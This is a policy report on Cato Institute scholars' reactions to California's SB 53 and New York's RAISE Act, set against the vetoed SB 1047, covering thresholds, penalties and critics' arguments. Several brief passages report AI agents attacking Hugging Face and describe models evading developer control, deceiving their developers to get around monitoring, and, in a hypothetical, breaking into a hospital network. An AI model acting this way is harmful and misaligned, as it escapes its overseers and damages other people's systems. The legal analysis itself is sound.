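# The Cato Institute's response to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

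## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and how do they differ from SB 1047?

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington. Its technology scholars generally prefer applying existing law to artificial intelligence to writing new rules for it. Cato disagrees with California and New York about whether a state should regulate how companies build, test and release the most capable AI models, as both states decided to do in 2025.

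Such models are called frontier models. Rules about building, testing or releasing them are model-level regulation, unlike rules about a particular use of AI, such as screening job applicants. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, are the first two state laws on the catastrophic risks of these models. Both descend from a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Cato scholars had argued against that bill, so it matters how much of it the two laws kept.

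### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses of the California Legislature in the last days of August 2024. It would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. This kind of cutoff, called a compute threshold, uses the amount of calculation in training as a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. The bill would also have applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training of a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

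Before training a model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to be capable of a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

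Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes committed by the model with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

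Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model and be able to shut down those customers' machines.

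Under SB 1047, a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. Many of the duties required "reasonable care". Faithfully following a good safety protocol would have counted as relevant evidence of that care, but a company that did so could still have lost in court.

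Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

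Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence. When he announced the veto, he also said he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts.

That expert working group produced a report in March 2025 that became the basis of SB 53, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The report's final version emphasized transparency and reporting. Wiener amended his new bill to match about a month after the final version came out, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

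### SB 53: disclosure in place of permission

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's 10^26 threshold but drops its $100 million cost test. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), any company that trains or starts to train a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

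The main one is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

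- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its response when a model reaches one, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of models it runs only in-house. The company decides what to say about each. California sets no danger threshold of its own and approves nothing in advance, but a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. An obvious weakness is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

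Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent of any outside evaluation. By default, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally.

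Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting these concerns anonymously.

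Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident violates the law but faces no fine under this provision.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information and keep their commitments. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no duty of reasonable care and no provision for damages. It doesn't require audits either, although an earlier draft would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Goodwin, another law firm, described SB 1047 as "a stricter version of the new law" in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which understates the difference.

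The test for which models are covered, however, barely changed. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for singling out models by size, but exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number of computing operations as its threshold. The legislature conceded his point in the law's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Objections to SB 1047's compute threshold therefore apply almost unchanged to SB 53, while objections to its liability provisions or release ban do not.

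### The two versions of the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differs a good deal from the law that will take effect, and was much closer to SB 1047. Gounardes (2025), the bill's sponsor in the State Senate, compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags when the Senate passed it on June 12. The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also counted as frontier models those that cost more than $5 million and were trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

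Those developers had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. They could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill had no shutdown requirement and created no new office. Criticism of the RAISE Act from mid-2025 was about this version of the bill.

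Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. For a few months, the enacted text differed from the agreed version. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned in January that the statute "as literally enacted" still used the old cost thresholds. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

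New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier article with a near-copy of SB 53. It now uses SB 53's coverage thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It drops the clause on distilled models, the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the separate duty to install safeguards. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

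New York also requires developers to register, which neither California measure does. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will run the law. The statement lists names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Developers share the cost of running the office, and a company that fails to file faces penalties of $1,000 a day. Registration is not a license, because the filing involves no judgment about whether a model is safe. But the office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so the law's requirements could expand without another vote of the legislature.

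New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days. New York's law has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules, although earlier drafts included both whistleblower protection and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's own. This is a small accommodation in the dispute over federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

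### One company under each text

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue last year spends $120 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then offers it in both states. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover the company as a large frontier developer, regardless of the training cost. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE bill would have covered it only if the computing cost more than $100 million, as it does here.

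The company then loses control of the model, which breaks into a hospital's network, and a patient suffers an injury as a result.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, risk assessment | Safety framework, transparency report | Safety protocol, test records, safeguards | Safety framework, transparency report, filing with state office |
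| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | Forbidden | No ban |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting the incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Highest fine, first violation | $12 million, plus possible damages | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The injury is not in itself a violation of SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, so the company owes no fine under either law if it published what it had to, followed its own framework and reported on time. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and could have sought the $12 million fine because of the injury.

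If instead nobody were hurt and the hospital lost $20 million, this would probably no longer be a critical safety incident under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The company would have to report the incident only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were broader. They covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if the episode demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

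In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this gap a mistake.

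### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Three weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may already have broken the law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

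On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint's caption cites California's general unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

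California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions, including the compute threshold. The RAISE Act takes effect the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, a requirement also in SB 1047.

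## What did Cato object to in SB 1047, and do those objections fit the later laws?

Cato published little argument against SB 1047. Most of it comes from a short essay that Cato scholar Jennifer Huddleston wrote while the bill was pending and a longer paper by an outside author that Cato published the year after the veto. The essay never names the bill, and the paper mentions it in only one sentence.

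### Huddleston and the Sacramento Effect

Huddleston published the essay *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* in Reason on June 7, 2024, having testified to Congress that March as a technology policy research fellow at Cato. The Sacramento Effect is the tendency of California's rules to become national practice. Its name comes from the "Brussels Effect", the similar influence of European Union rules on companies elsewhere.

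Huddleston used California's 2018 privacy law as a precedent for how a state law can affect the whole country. California's privacy rules protect its residents even when they act outside the state, so a company can't comply just by changing what it does inside California. Some rules are practical only if a company applies them nationwide. Even where separate products are possible, Huddleston argued, many companies would rather follow California's strict standard everywhere than manage several standards and risk breaking one. California has then in effect made national policy, unless a court strikes the law down or Congress overrides it.

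Huddleston thought AI was especially exposed to a single state's rules because a company can keep driverless cars out of a state but usually can't remove the development of a large language model from one. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, contrasts AI development with pig farming under California's rules. Farmers could follow those rules only for the pigs they raised for California, but AI developers can't divide a training run by state.

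This argument is convincing for training but less so for sales. A company can withhold a finished product from a place whose rules it dislikes, and some AI developers have done so in Europe. California is hard to leave because its market is large and many AI companies are based there.

The essay's other main claim is about cost. Huddleston suggested that a patchwork of state rules might be the best case. The essay argued that California's bill would more likely create compliance costs that only the largest companies could bear, and that these would take resources away from improving their products. It does not estimate those costs or discuss any specific provision of the bill.

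Huddleston refers only to "a new California bill", but it is almost certainly SB 1047. The essay is about a bill on developing foundation models, and it discusses California's proposals on self-checkout and call centers separately. The state Senate had passed SB 1047 on May 21, according to From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, which attacked the bill. The phrase alone doesn't identify the bill, because Rinehart (2024), in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, counted 31 AI bills before the legislature that May.

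Early versions of SB 1047 were more open-ended than the one Newsom vetoed. In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, said it would require developers to make "a positive safety determination" before training began (CalChamber 2024). The original definition of a covered model could also include models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. Huddleston's worry about smaller companies makes more sense when applied to those drafts.

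*Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024), another Cato paper from the same summer, makes related arguments without naming the bill. Inserra, then a Cato fellow for free expression and technology, argued that large AI companies had accepted rules they could manage but new competitors could not, and that this would leave users with fewer AI systems open to different viewpoints. He also wrote that companies should stop their models from giving instructions for bioweapons, a danger SB 1047 addressed, but he preferred existing law, voluntary codes and outside certification to new mandates.

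The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, praised Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in a statement titled *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024). Cato does not appear to have issued a statement on the veto.

### Levine on the cost of regulating early

*Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine 2025), which Cato published on June 10, 2025, contains the fullest argument. Joshua Levine was a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a separate think tank, and the paper carries Cato's usual disclaimer that the views are the author's own. Cato thought the paper worth publishing, but it is weaker evidence of Cato's position than a paper by its own staff would be.

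Opportunity cost is what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another. For AI rules, Levine includes administrative costs and lost output in the short run, and products and discoveries that never appear in the long run. The long-run losses are easy to overlook because people can't see what was never invented, such as a new medicine.

That is a fair point, but Levine never measures the cost. The paper cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, but doesn't estimate how much of that gain any state law would prevent. It also leaves out the damage a law would avoid if it prevented a disaster of the kind SB 1047 addressed.

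Levine sees rules on models themselves as the greatest threat, because a burden on the underlying technology affects everything people build with it. But the category is loose, since it includes a Utah law that Levine says creates no specific rules for models.

The paper mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, which Levine describes as prohibiting innovations until someone has shown them to be safe. Its main evidence is Europe's weaker technology sector. The seven largest American technology companies were together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest, 36 were American and three European. In 2023, American startups attracted more than two and a half times as much venture capital. Levine calls the EU's approach to regulating new technologies "a key culprit".

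These figures show a large gap between the US and the EU but don't isolate the effect of regulation. The two also differ in their capital markets, languages and general business law, and the paper controls for none of these. Inserra made a similar argument for Cato a year earlier, but blamed general business regulation as well as technology rules. The timing also weakens the case that these rules caused the gap, because Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already giants before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018 and its AI Act became law in 2024.

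Levine has better evidence in a 2022 working paper by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues on how the data protection law affected new apps. Studying one market before and after a rule takes effect can reveal more about cause than comparing two continents. But the data protection law applies to small app makers as well as large companies, so its effects are a poor guide to those of laws that place their main duties on a few of the richest AI developers.

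Levine's remaining objection is regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve special interests instead of the public. Established companies may welcome rules that keep competitors out, and Levine expected this mainly in audits and impact assessments, or in laws protecting particular jobs from automation. Levine notes that many people in the technology world opposed SB 1047 over "these specific concerns", citing an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Ng and an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Levine doesn't examine whether the bill would have led to capture.

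Just before that sentence, Levine concedes that oversight and transparency "can be important tools" for securing reasonable safeguards. Levine then warns that increasingly complex requirements favor large companies with legal and compliance teams.

The concession is relevant to SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law, but it isn't an endorsement. Levine wrote a month before *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) announced the amendments that gave SB 53 its present shape. Still, Levine advised officials to gather information about new technologies before restricting them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes SB 53 as an attempt to do much the same by producing evidence about AI risks for future policy.

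Huddleston and Levine both wrote before SB 53 and the RAISE Act took their final form, and neither made the comparison that follows.

### Cost to small firms

The $500 million revenue threshold removes most of this objection. A startup below it is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties and its fines, however large its models. For a company just above it, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

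Huddleston's claim was a poor fit even for the final SB 1047. The bill's main duties applied to developers spending $100 million on a model, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, and few small companies spend that much.

Small companies could have suffered indirectly, because many build on models that larger developers release for anyone to download and modify. If a developer feared liability for what others did with its model, it might stop releasing it. Critics raised this concern about open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), while Wiener replied that amendments had limited key duties to models under the developer's control. The later laws omit the release ban and the provision for damages, so even this indirect harm is much less likely.

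### Regulatory capture

The revenue line also weakens Levine's account of capture, which depends on small competitors facing the same paperwork as large ones.

Large companies did influence the law, however. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened it after industry lobbying. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Senator Scott Wiener also described the bill as turning companies' existing voluntary commitments into law, which means established developers had already accepted much of what it required.

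This partly matches Inserra's picture of big companies agreeing to rules they can manage. But Inserra and Levine feared that such companies would use regulation to block competitors. In California the lobbying weakened the law's duties, which therefore do little to keep competitors out. Startups have less reason to complain about that influence than people worried about catastrophic risk do.

Levine's warning about growing complexity may prove more useful than the capture argument as applied to the current laws. New York's new office can write further rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches. Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement. Levine expected capture to come through audits,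 though the case for that would still depend on which companies had to undergo them.

Levine's doubt that states have enough technical staff also applies to the later laws. It may matter more now, because SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on government to check their claims.

### Restraints on release

Levine objected to rules requiring companies to get approval before deploying a model they had altered or put to a new use. SB 1047 required no such approval, but its release ban came close to requiring it, as did the same ban in the June 2025 RAISE bill. Lawfare gave the example of a model that users could easily get to provide detailed instructions for a bioweapon.

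The objection hardly applies to the laws as they now stand. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This slightly overstates the gap, because a company's framework can include a binding promise to hold back a dangerous model.

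New York's registration requirement comes slightly closer to a restraint, but it isn't a license.

### Effects beyond the state

Huddleston's central argument applies almost fully to the later laws. A safety framework describes how a company trains, tests and secures its models, and a company would have little reason to maintain separate practices for Californians. Once the company publishes the framework, people everywhere can read it. The shortest reporting deadline may also affect what companies do outside New York, because a company that must meet the state's 72-hour limit will need to detect and assess incidents that quickly wherever they happen.

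California's influence has also spread through other legislatures, a route Huddleston's essay didn't emphasize. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that SB 53 could become a blueprint for other states and perhaps for Congress. New York then copied most of it, and by October 2026 three states had laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the three states' measures into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If Congress agreed, California's rule would become federal law.

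This success weakens the separate complaint about a patchwork. If every company follows California's rules, or every state copies them, companies face something close to a single standard. Cato writers still make the patchwork argument about technology rules in general. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño 2026), a Cato blog post about a proposed federal framework, called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". For frontier models, the remaining differences between California and New York are fairly small.

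The Sacramento Effect explains how far a state's rules reach beyond its borders, but whether that does harm depends on the rules. SB 1047 would have spread a shutdown requirement and a ban on some releases, while SB 53 spreads requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, which cost much less. Huddleston's objection to one state setting policy for the whole country applies to SB 53 regardless of that cost. Newsom never accepted that objection, even when he vetoed SB 1047.

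## What have Cato scholars said about the two laws themselves, and what have they conceded?

Cato's scholars have said almost nothing about SB 53 or the RAISE Act by name. No Cato post, news release or opinion article naming either law has turned up from the weeks around the two signings or the year since. A passing mention may exist, perhaps in what Cato wrote about federal proposals in the fall of 2026, but Cato does not seem to have taken a position on either law. This silence doesn't mean its scholars approve of the laws. Its technology scholars wrote a good deal about Congress and the White House in 2026, and they may have thought the federal debate mattered more.

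The closest thing to a direct record of Cato scholars' views on the two laws is a set of comments by Kevin Frazier, who helps lead an AI law program at the University of Texas and discussed both laws by name in 2025. The Cato Institute (2026) announced his appointment as an adjunct research fellow on February 6, 2026, after he made those comments, so they can't be taken as Cato's position.

### Frazier's critique of the RAISE bill

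Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, called the bill's goal of preventing mass casualties and billion-dollar disasters "laudable" but thought the bill a poor way to reach it. Lawfare published the article on June 3, 2025, nine days before the State Senate passed the bill and almost ten months before Hochul signed the amendments that made the law a near-copy of SB 53. Several of the article's arguments no longer apply, but one has become stronger.

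Frazier questioned the deterrent effect of the fines, pointing out that a large company might treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while the same fine could destroy a small one. The amendments cut the maximum for a first violation to $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. Small developers are now mostly safe from the fines because the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Frazier also expected labs below the bill's threshold to spend money preparing to cross it, but a company approaching $500 million in revenue can afford those preparations much more easily than a startup can.

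Frazier doubted that New York could enforce the bill well. Attorneys general are usually short of money and technical staff, so Frazier thought New York's attorney general might pursue the smallest labs, which have weaker compliance departments, and leave the largest alone. Frazier cited delays in enforcing California's privacy law as a warning, along with doubts about whether European governments with tight budgets would pay to enforce the EU's AI Act.

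New York's new office, which developers' fees will fund, partly answers this, but it will have to compete with AI companies for experts and may not get them. The prediction about small targets looks weaker, because California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although that case relies on older laws.

The amendments did most to address Frazier's objection to vague standards. The bill required "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of disaster, and banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk". Frazier asked how a developer could establish in advance that it had met these standards, when models can behave unpredictably and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Judges would have to decide, and Frazier, a former clerk at the Montana Supreme Court, warned that state judges often lack training in subjects like AI. An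 early mistake could become a precedent that later courts felt bound to follow.

The release ban and the separate duty to install safeguards are now gone. Courts may still have to decide what counts as a material risk of catastrophe, or whether a company kept a loosely worded promise, but those questions are narrower than whether releasing a model was reasonable.

Frazier predicted that labs would respond to the bill's release ban with ever-longer reports on their tests, which might amount to "accountability theatre". The amended law has no release ban, but it relies on documents even more heavily than the bill did, so his worry about paperwork still largely applies.

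Frazier also objected to yearly outside audits, which the bill required at the time. Frazier argued that there weren't enough qualified auditors, and that if courts in different states read similar laws differently, the same labs could face a series of state-specific auditors. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, so this argument now applies mainly to Illinois's audit requirement.

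Frazier concluded that the federal government should take charge of regulating AI. The practical case for this is weaker now that New York has amended its law to harmonize it with California's, a change the Carnegie Endowment noted. Frazier has also argued on constitutional grounds that Congress should decide such questions, and the amendments don't affect that view.

### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a legal scholar who is generally skeptical of AI regulation, answered Frazier later that month in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), a Lawfare commentary that the Institute for Law & AI republished. He was puzzled by writers who accept that AI could cause mass casualties and say they want targeted rules against that risk, but oppose the targeted bills that legislatures actually consider.

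Salib thought Frazier's criticisms would apply to almost any law, though he didn't think they were exactly wrong. All regulators have limited budgets, any given fine hurts a small company more than a large one, and every statute contains some vague terms, which can even help when nobody yet knows the best precautions. He argued that a critic therefore has to describe a better law and give some reason to think Congress will pass it. Salib saw little of either, and expected worse law or none if bills like RAISE failed.

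Salib also thought the fear of a patchwork of state laws was premature. No state then had a law on catastrophic AI risk, and a first law can't conflict with others. Later states could copy it more easily than write their own, and Congress could still step in if the number of state laws grew and they conflicted.

New York adopted most of California's text, which supports what Salib said about copying. Salib was also right that a federal law was not close. In November 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) still described light-touch federal regulation as an opportunity for the next Congress.

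Salib's prediction that a worse law would follow a failed bill has held up less well. SB 1047 failed, and a year later California enacted SB 53, which drops the release ban and the liability provisions. Someone who considered those provisions essential will agree that SB 53 is worse. But for critics who disliked vague duties and liability, opposing SB 1047 led to a better law.

### Frazier on SB 53

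Frazier gave his view of SB 53 in an interview with the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025). The interview was published on October 21, 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed the law. Frazier's co-host, Alan Rozenshtein, teaches law at the University of Minnesota.

Frazier disagreed with Wiener on many of the issues but said the deliberate effort to learn from SB 1047 "speaks highly of the legislative learning process". Rozenshtein was warmer about the contents of SB 53, calling its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cloud, "great".

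Frazier's main doubt was about the law's national reach. Frazier suggested that supporters of such bills wanted them to change how AI labs behave across the country, even though California objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders. Wiener replied that setting conditions for companies that do business in California is very different from imprisoning someone in another state for helping with an abortion.

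That answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well. It doesn't answer Frazier's next question, whether only Congress should set some rules, such as those on how companies train models, because they affect everyone. Wiener said that Congress could take over the field but had not come close to doing so, and pointed out that it had never passed a data privacy law either.

Frazier also asked why California would manage to implement its law when Colorado had repeatedly postponed its own AI act. Wiener was counting on the attorney general and public attention, and predicted "pretty good compliance", though some companies might abuse their right to redact trade secrets. Within a year the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The accusation gives Frazier's doubt some support, but it also shows outsiders checking a company against its published commitments, as Wiener had in mind.

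Rozenshtein said the two hosts had wondered whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener said it could, but that embarrassment would deter most companies from trying. The statute is stricter than Wiener described, at least for large frontier developers, because it requires them to have a framework.

### Londoño on voluntary testing and secrecy

Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, wrote several articles in 2026 on how the federal government should treat frontier models. The three from May, July and August don't mention either state law, but they show how much government involvement Londoño will accept.

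The May article, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), responded to Trump administration officials who wanted to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. New models that could quickly find and exploit software flaws had alarmed the officials. Londoño called their proposal an overcorrection but granted that more powerful models would "inevitably carry additional risks" and that "meaningful guardrails" were possible without a licensing system.

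Londoño's examples of such guardrails were voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes guidelines on managing AI risks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with most frontier companies. Londoño valued these tests as an early warning and as some independent check on companies' safety claims. To Londoño, a light touch ruled out "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". SB 53 falls between voluntary guardrails and rigid rules, since it is mandatory but lets companies choose their own safety practices.

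The voluntary system looked much less voluntary two weeks later, when Anthropic announced on June 12 that the government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers. In July, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that companies refusing the "pseudo-voluntary" tests could now expect retaliation.

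Londoño still opposed an FDA for AI but thought it would have some advantages over this, because a formal agency would at least have to give public reasons and hear appeals. The July article called on Congress to create a statutory regime with clear rules that apply "only to significant risks". This was a shift from May, when Londoño had presented the existing voluntary tools as enough. Londoño also wanted decisions to address specific risks rather than "broad concerns about perceived capacity or computing power". Londoño was discussing federal policy, but the same reasoning counts against the compute threshold in both state laws.

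In August, Axios reported that the White House would keep its updated AI testing framework secret. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objected that the public wouldn't know which companies the framework covered, what criteria the evaluators used or how they reached their results. Londoño added that independent researchers couldn't check the work and that people worried about AI safety would get no real assurance. Londoño accepted secrecy for details that might help someone mount a cyberattack, but saw no excuse for hiding basic definitions and criteria. Cato repeated the criticism the next day in a news release, *Cato’s Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026).

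SB 53 requires companies to publish much of what Londoño wanted from the White House, such as their criteria for judging a model dangerous. If outsiders need this kind of information to trust a government's verdict on a model, they also need it to trust a company's.

But Londoño was criticizing government secrecy. A libertarian can consistently want officials to explain how they judge private companies and still oppose forcing those companies to publish their own plans. The August post proposed that the White House reconsider or that Congress legislate, and it didn't suggest that states step in. It is good evidence that Londoño values publication, but it gives little reason to think Londoño supports a state mandate.

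### Cato on similar federal duties

Cato's response to a federal proposal is better evidence of its views on mandates. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, much as SB 53 does.

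In a primer on the draft, the Cato Institute reviewed these duties largely favorably. It said companies would have to "show their work", leaving a record that regulators could consult if something went wrong. Companies could still build risky models as long as they planned for the risks, and the government could punish those that lied or failed to disclose. Cato concluded that the draft seemed to balance most safety concerns against the danger of overly prescriptive vetting before release. This assessment was much more favorable than Levine's remark a year earlier that transparency can be an important tool.

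The federal draft is stricter than SB 53 in that it would require licensed outside auditors to examine each large developer twice a year. Cato warned that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture, but thought independent auditors might stop a government from using unfounded safety claims against companies it disliked. The primer doesn't discuss the shortage of auditors, which Frazier had cited as an objection to the RAISE bill.

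Cato's greatest concern was that most of the system would expire after three years, an unusual worry for a libertarian think tank. The concern stems from the events of June 12, which the primer treats as a sign of what companies face without settled rules. A predictable duty to publish looked like a lighter burden than sudden export controls.

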